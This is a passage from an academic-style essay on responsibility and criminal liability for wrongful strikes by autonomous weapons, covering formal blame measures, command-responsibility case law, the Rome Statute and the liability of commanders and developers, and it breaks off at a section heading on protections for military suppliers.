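Let k be the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on a person's act. That person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 0 if the act wasn't a cause. In a 6–5 vote, every vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has degree 1. In an 11–0 vote, five other people must switch sides before one person's vote matters, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6.

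This definition takes the facts as known. The degree of blame depends instead on what the person believed before acting. One lists the situations that the person considered possible, works out the degree of responsibility in each, and takes the average, weighted by probability:

blame = Σ Pr(s) × responsibility(s), summed over the possible situations s.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0. But if each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has degree of blame 1/10.

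We can also calculate the degree of blame from the beliefs the person should have had. Suppose a doctor gives a patient with high blood pressure a drug that is dangerous for such patients, and the patient dies. If the doctor had never heard of the danger, the degree of blame is 0 given the doctor's actual beliefs, but high given the beliefs of a doctor who had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure.

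### The drone with and without its operator

In the first version of the invented drone, any one of the four people could have prevented a wrongful strike: the analyst by not defining the target class, the developer by not supplying the recogniser, the commander by not launching the drone, or the operator by rejecting the target. So k is 0 and the degree of responsibility is 1 for each of them. In the second version, which has no operator, the other three still have degree 1.

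The recogniser's role doesn't change this result. Sparrow argued that a truly autonomous weapon's own choice comes between the commander and the deaths, and lawyers sometimes reason this way about human choices. Chockler and Halpern discuss an example from the legal scholars Hart and Honoré, in which one person throws a lit cigarette into the bracken by a forest and another deliberately pours oil on the dying fire. Hart and Honoré count only the second person as the cause of the forest fire, but Chockler and Halpern also count the first if the second wouldn't otherwise have started a fire. In their model, a machine's "choice" doesn't by itself stop the commander from being a cause of the deaths.

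The commander's degree of blame does change when the operator is removed. A commander who knows the drone's error rates expects 1 launch in 1,000 to cause a wrongful strike with the operator, and 1 in 100 without. Since the commander has degree of responsibility 1 whenever such a strike happens, these probabilities are also the degrees of blame per launch. The second row of the table gives the figures for a commander who thinks the recogniser errs much less often.

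| What the commander believes | Blame per launch with the operator | Blame per launch without the operator |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser errs once in 100 launches | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| The recogniser errs once in 10,000 launches | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

If the commander's belief about the recogniser stays the same, removing the operator multiplies the commander's blame by ten. But that belief may well change at the same time. Suppose the manufacturer tells the commander that the new version's recogniser errs only once in 10,000 launches, and the commander has good reason to believe it. If the true rate is still 1 in 100, wrongful strikes become ten times as common, while the commander's blame falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. A developer who knew the true rate has a degree of blame of 0.01, a hundred times the commander's.

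A lot therefore depends on whether the belief was reasonable. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. On this view, an executive who didn't foresee a subordinate's particular mistake is still responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. A commander who never asked for the test results would get 0.01, the same figure as a commander who had read them.

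These figures also describe the decision as it looked before the launch. After the lorry is hit, the commander knows that the launch led to a wrongful strike, so the figure is 1 with or without an operator. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories differ on whether to judge people by what they believed, what they should have believed, or what they learned afterwards. Removing the operator increases the commander's blame only under the first two standards, which seem the right ones for judging a decision to take a risk.

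If all four people know the rates, each has a degree of blame of 0.001 per launch, for a total of 0.004. Without the operator, the remaining three have 0.01 each, for a total of 0.03. Their blame rises because each now contributes to a more dangerous system, and their combined increase is larger than the operator's former share.

A chain with a different structure gives the opposite pattern. Suppose either of two officers can clear a strike, and both do. Neither approval was necessary, but each would have been if the other officer had refused. So k is 1, and each officer has degree of responsibility 1/2. If the army removes one of them, the other has degree 1. Responsibility becomes more concentrated, yet the strikes are no more dangerous than before. They may be rarer, since the removed officer can no longer approve targets that the remaining one rejects.

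Real kill chains contain both kinds of link. Finding the target, checking it and firing are all necessary steps, but several people may each have the authority to approve the same strike. To predict how replacing a person with a machine affects responsibility, we have to know whether that person could stop the strike alone. The operator of the invented drone could, but when either of two officers can approve a strike, neither can stop it alone.

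The second kind of link also invites an excuse that Thompson thinks is especially common in organisations: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson replies that if the excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others, and then nobody is responsible. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, likewise, a backup can lower a person's degree of responsibility but doesn't bring it to zero. American courts often don't reduce it at all. Chockler and Halpern quote the principle that a defendant's responsibility "does not decrease just because another wrongdoer was also" a cause of the injury.

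### How much the operator adds

A degree of responsibility of 1 means that the operator could have stopped a particular strike, but it doesn't measure how often an operator changes what the weapon does. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, wanted a measure that designers could use before anyone fires the weapon. They objected that the 1/(k + 1) formula applies only to a past event whose actions and outcome are known, whereas a designer needs an average over many future events.

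Their measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about something. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Let Y be the machine's classification of an object and Z be what the whole system does, which is either to strike or not. The human share of responsibility is

H(Z | Y) / H(Z),

the uncertainty about the strike that remains once we know the machine's classification, divided by the uncertainty we started with. If the operator always follows the machine, Y tells us everything about Z and the human share is 0. If the operator ignores the machine completely, the share is 1.

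Douer and Meyer applied this to an imagined weapon that sorts objects into targets and non-targets. The operator has some independent evidence and makes the final decision. The operator's share fell below 20 percent when the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as good. When they were equally good, the share was 40–60 percent if both were accurate and 60–80 percent if both were poor, since an operator has little reason to rely on a poor machine.

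Operators also kept a larger share of the responsibility when their priorities differed from the designers'. With a machine three times as good as the operator, the operator's share was under 10 percent if operator and designers weighed mistakes similarly, but 40–50 percent if they weighed them very differently. An operator who cares much more about sparing civilians than the designers do has a reason to overrule even an accurate machine.

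In Douer and Meyer's model, a perfectly rational operator with unlimited time makes the same choice whether in the loop or on it. They acknowledge that the model leaves out time pressure. It also assumes that the operator knows exactly how good the machine is and has evidence independent of the machine's. Real operators with a few seconds to decide are likely to behave differently in the two positions.

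Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading. An operator who has a formal duty to prevent wrongful strikes but very little influence over them may become a moral crumple zone.

This is a reasonable worry, but an operator with a small share can still prevent most wrongful strikes. Suppose that in 100 launches the invented drone's recogniser proposes a real rocket launcher 49 times, something else once and nothing the other 50 times. The operator confirms every real launcher and still rejects 9 in 10 of the wrong proposals. The drone then strikes after 98.2 percent of proposals and never without one, which gives the operator a share of only about 6.5 percent. The share is small because it covers all the drone's behaviour, and the operator agrees with the recogniser almost every time.

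A high score can be just as misleading. If the operator ignored the video and decided each proposal by coin toss, the share would rise to about 62 percent, even though half of the recogniser's errors would get through instead of a tenth. Douer and Meyer's results exclude such operators because they assume rational ones, but their formula still covers them. The measure captures how hard it is to predict the operator's decisions from the machine's output, and an operator can be unpredictable without having good judgement.

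It also can't show whether an operator with a share of 0 is to blame. One such operator may have had only the machine's output to go on, while another may have had a clear video and not watched it. Only the second deserves blame, for not watching the video, which is also why that operator's share is 0.

### A theorem about feedback loops

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, ask when it is possible to divide responsibility for an outcome into shares at all. They let machines hold shares as well as people, and require four things:

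1. Anyone with a share must have had some causal effect on the outcome.
2. Nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome when they acted.
3. At least one share must be more than trivial.
4. The shares must add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem concerns systems in which people and machines influence each other in a loop. They score each machine's autonomy from 0 to 1 as the product of how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest score among the machines in such loops. They argue that the loop has some outcomes that no member can foresee with a probability above 1 − Λ, because that would mean predicting what the machines will do.

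If the smallest loop has n members, their shares can't add up to more than n(1 − Λ). This is less than 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n, a threshold that Tibebu and Shemtaga call the accountability horizon. In a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. If Λ is 0.7, each of the three members can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so at least a tenth of it belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that extra audits or oversight boards can't change this unless they also make the machines less autonomous.

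The proof assumes that each machine's behaviour is a mixture of following human wishes and acting on its own, and that the loop settles into a single stable pattern. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the result on 3,000 randomly generated systems. They note that this shows the model is consistent, not that real systems resemble it.

The invented drone has no such loop, because influence runs one way, from the analyst, the developer and the commander to the recogniser and then to the strike. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that responsibility in one-way systems can always be divided. That might not be true of a swarm of drones that adjusted its proposals to the operator's answers during an attack.

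However, their conditions seem to fail even for the drone. In the version without an operator, the analyst, the developer and the commander could each foresee a wrongful strike with a probability of 0.01 per launch, so the second condition limits each of them to a share of 0.01. On the figures above, 1 in 50 of the recogniser's proposals is wrong, which limits its share to 0.02. Together they can bear at most 0.05 of the responsibility, so at least 95 percent of it belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result by assuming that the limits add up to at least 1, which is implausible for rare accidents.

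I think the second condition is the mistake.

A low probability of harm can make a risk more excusable, but it doesn't limit the responsibility of someone who had no good reason to take the risk. Otherwise, a drunk driver who had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing somebody and did so would bear at most a thousandth of the responsibility for the death.

The fourth condition is doubtful too. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend it partly by citing joint and several liability, the legal rule that lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers. But because that rule makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss, their liabilities add up to more than 1. The theorem shows that one way of dividing responsibility fails when machines become very autonomous, but people in the loop could still be seriously to blame.

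### Duties and roles

The mechanic who fuelled the drone also has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the wrongful strike, since the drone couldn't have flown without fuel. A mechanic who knew the error rates would have the same degree of blame as the commander. Hardly anyone would accept this, because it isn't the mechanic's job to decide whether the drone is safe to launch.

Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure, and they deliberately left out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them. They agree that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for example, but judging whether the bombing was wrong also requires asking what else he could have done. Similarly, the commander's figure of 0.01 is the same whether the army removed the operator to save money or because the enemy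 was jamming the link. The two cases would be very different under Simpson and Müller's requirement to make the risk as low as feasible.

Many people help cause any large failure, and on Thompson's account we pick out the important causes by asking who didn't do what we expect of someone in their position. An oil company executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the workers on the rig, but still be one of its most important causes if the executive neglected a duty. Similarly, an official who approved the drone without reading the test results may be more to blame than the commander who launched it, although both have degree 1.

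Describing the failure precisely also helps. Investigators may find it impossible to say who is responsible for "the civilian deaths in the campaign", but quite easy to find out who decided not to test the recogniser in smoke. They don't always want to identify individuals, however. Thompson criticises the commission on the September 11 attacks for declining to blame individuals. One of its co-chairs said that assigning such blame would have "blown the commission apart". The commission instead reported that "information was not shared", which gave reformers little idea of whose job to change.

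Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that when political leaders "take responsibility", they usually suffer few consequences and the search for the people who made the mistakes often ends. This is a problem for Champagne and Tonkens's blank check, unless whoever accepts the blame is actually punished and the investigation continues.

Thompson proposes assigning duties in advance. After a failure, investigators should separate individual mistakes from defects in the organisation, and name particular people to watch for and correct such defects. These overseers need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the best information tends to come from friends inside the organisation.

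An army that removes the drone's operator also removes the only person whose job was to catch the recogniser's errors. It could give somebody else the duty to measure the error rate in each new region, and the authority to ground the drones if the rate rises. As Thompson admits, this solves the problem of many hands by adding another person. But if that person doesn't measure the error rate and a drone destroys a lorry, we will know whom to blame, however many other people contributed to the strike.

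## Command responsibility and the criminal liability of commanders

A court may be unable to convict the person who is to blame for a wrongful strike. Prosecutors have two ways to charge a commander whose autonomous weapon has killed civilians. One is command responsibility, which treats the commander as a superior who failed to control the weapon, much as if soldiers had done the killing. The other treats the commander as the attacker and the weapon as a tool. Command responsibility requires less proof of what the commander knew, but courts developed it for human subordinates. The second charge is easier to apply to machines, but it usually fails unless the commander more or less meant to hit civilians.

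### Four trials

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of the Japanese army in the Philippines in October 1944. Over the following months, Japanese troops murdered tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. An American military commission tried Yamashita for failing to control his men. Prosecutors didn't charge him with ordering the killings or knowing about them. Yamashita said he couldn't have known because American attacks had cut his communications. The commission sentenced him to death. It reasoned that a commander may be guilty when atrocities are widespread and he makes no effective attempt to discover and stop them.

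In February 1946 the US Supreme Court let Yamashita's death sentence stand. The majority held that commanders must take the measures within their power and appropriate in the circumstances to protect civilians and prisoners. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, partly because American forces had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's control over his troops and were now going to execute him for lacking that control. Lawyers still disagree about whether the commission inferred that he must have known of his troops' crimes or punished him for his position alone.

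In 1971, an American court-martial applied a much more lenient standard to Captain Ernest Medina, whose company had killed several hundred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. The judge told the jury that Medina was responsible for his men's killings only if he actually knew that they were killing civilians, or were about to, and wrongfully failed to stop them. Being their commander, or being nearby, was not enough. Yamashita might well have been acquitted under the same instructions. Medina said that he had found out too late, and the jury acquitted him after about an hour.

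The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a standard between these two. Its Čelebići case was about a prison camp in Bosnia where guards murdered and tortured Serb detainees in 1992. The judges convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp, because in practice he could have prevented the crimes or punished the guards. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, an influential figure in the local war effort, because he didn't have that control over the camp. A superior who didn't know about the crimes could still be guilty if he had "reason to know" of them, meaning he had information that should have prompted him to investigate. But the appeals judges held in 2001 that failing to look for such information was not in itself a crime.

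Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese armed movement and sent its troops into the Central African Republic in 2002 to help the president there survive a coup attempt. The troops murdered, raped and looted. In March 2016 Bemba became the first person the International Criminal Court convicted through command responsibility. The trial judges found that he knew about the crimes and could have done far more, including withdrawing his troops. In June 2018 the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two, mainly because of what he had done about the crimes rather than what he knew. He had set up an inquiry and had a few soldiers tried. The majority thought the trial judges had underestimated how hard it was to investigate from a distance in a foreign country. They held that a commander must take necessary and reasonable measures, but that judges shouldn't fault him for not taking every further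 step they can think of afterwards.

Grounding a drone is much easier than disciplining soldiers in another country, so a commander who kept launching drones that were killing civilians would have trouble using Bemba's defence. But once a drone has flown out of contact, the commander may have no reasonable measure left to take.

### Article 28

Bemba's judges applied Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. A military commander is guilty under it if all of the following are true:

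1. The accused is a military commander or effectively acts as one.
2. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime that the Court can try, such as intentionally attacking civilians.
3. They did so as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly.
4. The commander knew that they were committing such crimes or were about to, or should have known in the circumstances.
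5. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them to the authorities who could investigate.

Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) condenses these elements into a relationship, knowledge and a failure to act, and traces the rule to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war. The fourth element is harder to prove against civilian superiors. A defence minister who didn't know about the crimes is guilty only if they consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes.

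People who worry about autonomous weapons look to Article 28 because of the words "should have known". Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) point out in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that a court can convict a superior for failing to find something out. The person who commits the crime must normally have acted with intent. A commander who carelessly sends out a badly tested drone therefore looks like a good candidate for liability under Article 28.

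There is less agreement about what such a commander ought to find out. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue that commanders have to keep up with the technology. They say a commander who knows that a software update would make the weapon more accurate but doesn't install it could be negligent.

### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

The second element is difficult to meet because a drone would have to belong to the commander's forces and commit a crime. A superior is liable under this doctrine only if a subordinate has committed a crime. Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that a drone can't commit one because it has no mental state, and that command responsibility would therefore never be available.

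In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, Spadaro (2023) develops this literal objection, largely in reply to Buchan and Tsagourias. Spadaro first argues that a commander does not have the relationship with a weapon that command responsibility requires. The judges at Bemba's trial listed ten signs of effective control, including the power to give orders, to promote and discipline people, and to send troops into battle and withdraw them. Buchan and Tsagourias think a commander has similar powers over an autonomous weapon, since the commander can direct it, replace it, or confine it to a certain area and time. Spadaro replies that commanders have these powers over every weapon, and nobody suggests treating the others as subordinates.

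Spadaro also points out that a superior must be able to punish crimes or report them for prosecution, and one can't do either to a drone. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that reprogramming or deactivating the weapon could count as punishment. Spadaro doubts that this serves any of the purposes of punishment, and concludes that the commander can't have effective control in the legal sense. This seems to me the weaker part of the argument, because Bemba's trial judges defined effective control as the ability to prevent or repress crimes *or* to report them, and a commander who can ground the drones can prevent many crimes.

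The lack of a crime by a subordinate is a bigger obstacle. Buchan and Tsagourias try to get around it by analogy with excuses such as insanity. Suppose an insane soldier shoots prisoners. The soldier isn't culpable, but the legal scholar Chantal Meloni argues that a commander who could have prevented the shooting still is. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that the subordinate doesn't have to be guilty. If a drone attacks civilians, the physical part of the crime has happened, and they think this is enough to make the superior liable.

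Spadaro answers that excuses are for exceptional cases, whereas a machine can never form the mental element. One could press the point further. A drone that takes a lorry for a rocket launcher is less like the insane soldier than like a sane one who honestly makes the same mistake. That soldier has committed no crime, so the soldier's commander has none to answer for. If we are going to treat the drone as a soldier, its commander should get the benefit of the same rule. (The analogy with insanity works better for Sparrow's imaginary aircraft, which deliberately kills soldiers who have surrendered.)

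Buchan and Tsagourias's extension is also harder to apply to weapons that operate more out of contact, where a way to hold the commander liable is needed more. They say that a commander keeps effective control of a weapon through constant, real-time monitoring, with the ability to correct its instructions or abort the attack. That describes a weapon with a person on the loop, and such control is harder to show when the weapon is out of contact for longer.

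The literal objection is probably right under current law. The Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Article 28 isn't exactly the definition of a crime, but judges would likely be reluctant to decide that "forces" includes equipment. Some scholars would rather change the doctrine than stretch it. Neha Jain and Peter Margulies have each proposed a version that accommodates machines, and James Kraska favours a broader "command accountability" that includes administrative penalties. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) concludes that command responsibility "fails when applied" to such weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies, but later recommends it as a key way to hold commanders liable for weapons with foreseeable defects. The recommendation is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the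 earlier conclusion.

A court can still use Article 28 when a human subordinate commits a crime with an autonomous weapon. If a captain sends a drone to attack a refugee camp, the captain's colonel can be guilty of failing to stop the captain. Spadaro also thinks the doctrine is still a useful guide to what superiors must supervise, and Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, proposes it as a model for defining meaningful human control.

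### The commander as the attacker

Direct liability avoids the question of subordinates. Gaeta (2024) argues in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that whoever uses an autonomous weapon in an attack performs the attack, even when the software selects the target and even when the user intended a different one. The crime of attacking civilians requires somebody to direct or launch an attack, and the commander has done that, so Sparrow's worry that the weapon's own choice comes between the commander and the deaths has little force here.

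More than one person may be responsible for the same attack. Gaeta notes that "directing" an attack seems to cover all the steps of the decision, while "launching" one seems to cover only the use of force. A colonel who chose the area and time could therefore have directed an attack that a lieutenant launched.

At the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a crime even if the weapon misses and nobody dies. Under Additional Protocol I, the attack must also cause death or serious injury. Bo and colleagues warn that this causal link may be hard to prove when nobody can reconstruct how the weapon reached its decision.

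The mental element is more difficult. Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires both intent and knowledge. People intend an act if they mean to do it, and they intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

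A commander who launches a drone means to launch it, but the Court's Elements of Crimes, which lists what a prosecutor must prove for each crime, also requires intent about the object of the attack. The commander must have meant to attack civilians, or at least have been practically certain that the weapon would.

That leaves out most commanders who take risks. Common-law countries call it recklessness when someone knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk of causing harm. Many European systems have a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees that harm is likely and accepts it or is indifferent to it. Many scholars think that Article 30 excludes recklessness, and the judges who confirmed the charges against Bemba in 2009 held that it excludes *dolus eventualis* too. But the crime of attacking civilians has its own wording ("intentionally"), and some lawyers argue that this could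 include *dolus eventualis*.

In the hypothetical drone without an operator, the recogniser selects a wrong target in 1 launch in 100. A commander who knows this is aware of a risk, but is far from certain that any particular launch will hit a civilian lorry. Over 1,000 launches, however, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is above 99.99 percent, compared with about 63 percent with an operator. Could a prosecutor argue that the commander of the whole campaign knew that such a strike would occur "in the ordinary course of events"?

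I doubt this argument would work. Ordinary bombs and shells also go astray at predictable rates, so it would make nearly every long air campaign a crime. Judges usually look at particular attacks, and in each one the commander was aiming at rocket launchers. The argument becomes more convincing as the error rate rises. If half of the drone's strikes in some district hit civilian lorries, the commander could hardly claim to be attacking only launchers there.

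### What "wilfully" covers

Additional Protocol I requires states to punish people who "wilfully" attack civilians. According to the Red Cross's commentary on the treaty, this includes someone who isn't certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. It doesn't include ordinary negligence, where a person never thinks about the result. International tribunals have largely followed this reading, although some lawyers dispute it.

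The Yugoslavia tribunal applied Additional Protocol I in 2003 to Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The attack had to be intentional, but it was enough that the attacker should have been aware that the victims were civilians. Gaeta reads this as accepting recklessness about the victims' civilian status. A commander who unjustifiably sends a drone into a crowded district, knowing that it mistakes lorries for launchers, might therefore be guilty under the Protocol but not at the International Criminal Court.

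In practice a prosecution under Additional Protocol I depends on national courts, which use their own definitions of intent and recklessness. The United States hasn't ratified either treaty.

The Rome Statute has another gap. The law of war prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective. Gaeta argues that the Court can try such an attack as a crime in its own right only if it was disproportionate and took place in a war between states. The attacker must also have known that the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. One destroyed lorry in every hundred launches probably wouldn't meet that test. Bo and colleagues add that it is unsettled whether a weapon that searches an area for several separate targets is directed at a specific objective.

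Attackers also have a duty to take feasible precautions to verify their targets and to choose weapons that limit harm to civilians. A commander who launches the drone without an operator when the version with one was available may well violate this duty. Such a violation isn't a war crime in itself under either treaty, but prosecutors may use it as evidence that the commander wanted to hit civilians. Some states punish it as a disciplinary offence, and some treat certain negligent violations as war crimes under national law.

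Suppose a commander sees on live video that a drone is about to hit a school bus and ignores the abort button. The commander plainly knows about the children, but may not have performed the required act. It is unclear whether failing to call off an attack counts as committing one, because the states that drafted the Rome Statute couldn't agree on a general rule about omissions. (Additional Protocol I does require states to act against serious violations that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so.) The difficulty is reversed when a drone is out of contact, because the commander clearly acted but lacked the knowledge.

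### Is the gap any worse than with soldiers?

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law who also advises the Court's prosecutor on war crimes, thinks critics exaggerate the problem. Human soldiers already kill civilians without committing crimes. A soldier may honestly mistake a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank, or fire a reliable missile that malfunctions. In a 2023 article, Heller argued that a responsibility gap created by autonomous weapons should worry us only if it is larger than the one we already have. He expects these weapons to become better than soldiers at recognising targets, which should mean fewer such mistakes.

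Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees that an accountability gap already exists but denies that we have to accept it. Armies often use the word "mistake" for failures that several people helped to cause. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how this happens in an ordinary air strike. The staff officer thinks the commander pushed for a low casualty estimate, the commander thinks the intelligence was good, and everybody can believe somebody else was at fault. Bo expects software to add more layers to this process, and questions whether we can compare human and machine errors with so few statistics on the human ones.

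Heller may be right that an honest mistake by a drone is no more criminal than one by a pilot, and Bo may also be right that the law lets too many careless people go unpunished in both cases. If the problem is that the International Criminal Court doesn't punish recklessness, states could amend its Statute so that it does, and the change would apply to people who drop bombs themselves as well as to people who launch drones.

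Heller's comparison also combines the number of wrongful strikes with the number for which no one is criminally liable, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that, in every 1,000 attacks, human crews make 20 wrongful strikes, of which 12 are honest mistakes and eight are deliberate. Autonomous drones make only 15, all of them errors for which no human is criminally liable. The drones kill fewer civilians, but the number of wrongful strikes with no offender rises from 12 to 15, which is a larger gap by Heller's own test. Heller would presumably still prefer the drones, since Heller's overall argument is about reducing harm.

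*The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2025) concentrates its reply to Bo on whether machines will make fewer errors and doesn't return to accountability. But it does place the burden of proof on the state to show that its weapon would comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers in the situation at hand. The state could meet that burden only by measuring error rates, which would make it harder for its commanders to plead ignorance.

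These are all predictions about what courts would do. Bo wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system. Bo expects future cases to focus less on what people intended and more on which risks they could foresee and whom they failed to supervise.

### Three commanders and a drone

Three hypothetical commanders each launch the invented drone without an operator and destroy a civilian lorry. The first knew that the drone misidentified civilian vehicles. The second had test reports showing the problem and ignored them. The third asked the right questions, but the army's testing office supplied false results. The table splits the first commander into two cases, because liability depends heavily on how likely the error was.

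| Commander | As attacker, International Criminal Court | As attacker, Additional Protocol I | As superior, if a drone could be a subordinate and commit a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that the drone would almost certainly hit civilians | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Knew that it did so in 1 launch in 100 | Probably not guilty | Guilty if the risk was unjustifiable | Arguably guilty |
| Ignored the test reports | Not guilty without actual knowledge | Guilty only if aware of an unjustifiable risk | Guilty, having had reason to know |
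| Was misled | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless there were warning signs |

The last column shows what Buchan and Tsagourias's extension would add to current law, which is mainly liability for the second commander. At present, that commander's liability depends on why he or she didn't read the reports. An officer who avoided reading them because he or she suspected what they contained foresaw the risk and may have been reckless. An officer who was simply lazy was negligent, and neither treaty makes negligence sufficient for the criminal liability of someone who carries out an attack. An army could still discipline the lazy officer, and some countries could prosecute.

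A commander who was misled has the best defence. Bo and colleagues argue that users of a weapon may assume that the people involved earlier, such as those who tested it and wrote the manual, acted in good faith. Crootof (2016) writes in *War Torts* that even if an autonomous weapon sank a cruise ship or shot down a passenger jet, nobody would be criminally liable unless someone had acted intentionally or recklessly, however much the incident looked like a war crime.

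That protection has limits. A manual often sets out where and when the weapon is safe to use, and a commander who ignores those instructions gives prosecutors evidence of intent or knowledge. The protection may also run out over time. Once the assessments after each strike show burnt-out lorries, the third commander can no longer rely on the false test results, and by the tenth lorry may be in much the same position as the first commander.

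Suppose a commander sends a drone with a human operator to attack a column of refugees, and the operator recognises them but confirms the strike anyway. Both are guilty, the operator for carrying out the attack and the commander for ordering it. Without the operator, the commander becomes the principal offender, the person who commits the crime directly. The commander is no guiltier than before, but no longer needs the cooperation of someone who might have refused.

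Now suppose that the commander is merely careless, and the operator has been knowingly confirming strikes on civilian lorries. The operator is a war criminal, and under Article 28 the commander is also criminally responsible, because he should have known and did nothing. If the army replaces the operator with software that hits lorries by mistake, a commander who supervises it just as carelessly has no criminal subordinate and didn't intend to attack civilians, so no one is liable at the International Criminal Court. The deliberate crimes have stopped, which is a real benefit, but the court can no longer punish the commander's carelessness.

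Removing the operator changes little if the operator would only have made an honest mistake. Neither the operator nor the commander would have been guilty of a crime before the Court, and a commander who launches the drone without an operator would not be guilty either. Heller has this kind of case in mind.

In larger forces, removing the operator only partly weakens command responsibility. The officer who orders the launch becomes the last human in the kill chain, and that officer's superiors can still be liable under Article 28 for the officer's crimes. A colonel who should have known that a captain was deliberately sending drones after civilians is as exposed to prosecution as before. But if the captain was only careless, the captain has committed no crime that the Court can try, so the colonel and everyone above the colonel cannot be liable under Article 28 either.

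The official who falsified the test results may be criminally liable. The Rome Statute also covers people who commit a crime through someone else, whether or not that other person is guilty. If the official falsified the results in order to have civilians killed, a court could treat the misled commander as the official's instrument. An official who only wanted the drone to enter service on time would be much harder to convict of a war crime.

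## Developers, contractors and states: liability and official rules

Many people expect that when a machine takes the last step of a kill chain, responsibility will move to whoever built the machine. They are partly right. In the invented drone, somebody had to set the confidence threshold at which the recogniser flags a vehicle. With a low threshold, the drone finds more rocket launchers but also destroys more lorries. Without an operator to catch most of these errors, a developer who sets the threshold carelessly is more to blame, just as a careless analyst is when no pilot checks the analyst's work.

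Removing the last human from a kill chain does not automatically make developers or contractors liable. Criminal courts can seldom hold developers responsible, and American law protects military suppliers from many of the lawsuits that a car maker would face.

### Why prosecutors rarely reach developers

A developer may finish a target-recognition system years before a war begins, without knowing where the army will use it or against whom. The crime of attacking civilians concerns a particular attack, and a developer who did not know about that attack can hardly have intended it. But if someone builds a weapon to kill civilians, a court could treat them as committing the crime through whoever launches it.

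Prosecutors might instead charge the developer with aiding and abetting, or helping somebody else commit a crime. Courts have convicted suppliers on this basis. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a pest-control firm that had supplied the gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz. It found that the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, knew the SS was killing people with the gas, and sentenced them to death. It acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn. The court's legal adviser had told the judges that knowledge couldn't make Drosihn guilty unless he could also influence or prevent the deliveries. A junior engineer at a weapons company could make the same defence.

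Tesch and Weinbacher knew about killings already under way, whereas the drone's developer knows only that the recogniser will sometimes be wrong. International judges also disagree about whether knowledge is enough to convict an accomplice. In 2013 the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a general who had sent weapons and officers to the Bosnian Serb army, because he hadn't specifically directed this help at the army's crimes. A year later, a different panel of the tribunal's appeals judges rejected that requirement. Under the Rome Statute's stricter test, an accomplice must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A company that sells software to make money usually has no such purpose, even if it suspects what the customer will do.

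Convicting a developer as an accomplice also requires a crime that the developer assisted, and a commander who is merely careless has probably committed none that the International Criminal Court can try. This counts against the idea that automation transfers criminal responsibility to developers, because they are easier to convict as accomplices when the person who used the weapon is guilty too.

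The Court can try only human beings, so a prosecutor couldn't avoid these problems by charging the company. One team may have labelled the images, another trained the recogniser and a third written the manual. The prosecutor would have to find one person with both the knowledge and the influence that Drosihn lacked. National prosecutors could sometimes charge offences based on negligence, such as manslaughter, but they would need jurisdiction over a death in a foreign war and evidence that one engineer's carelessness caused it.

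### The American shield for military suppliers

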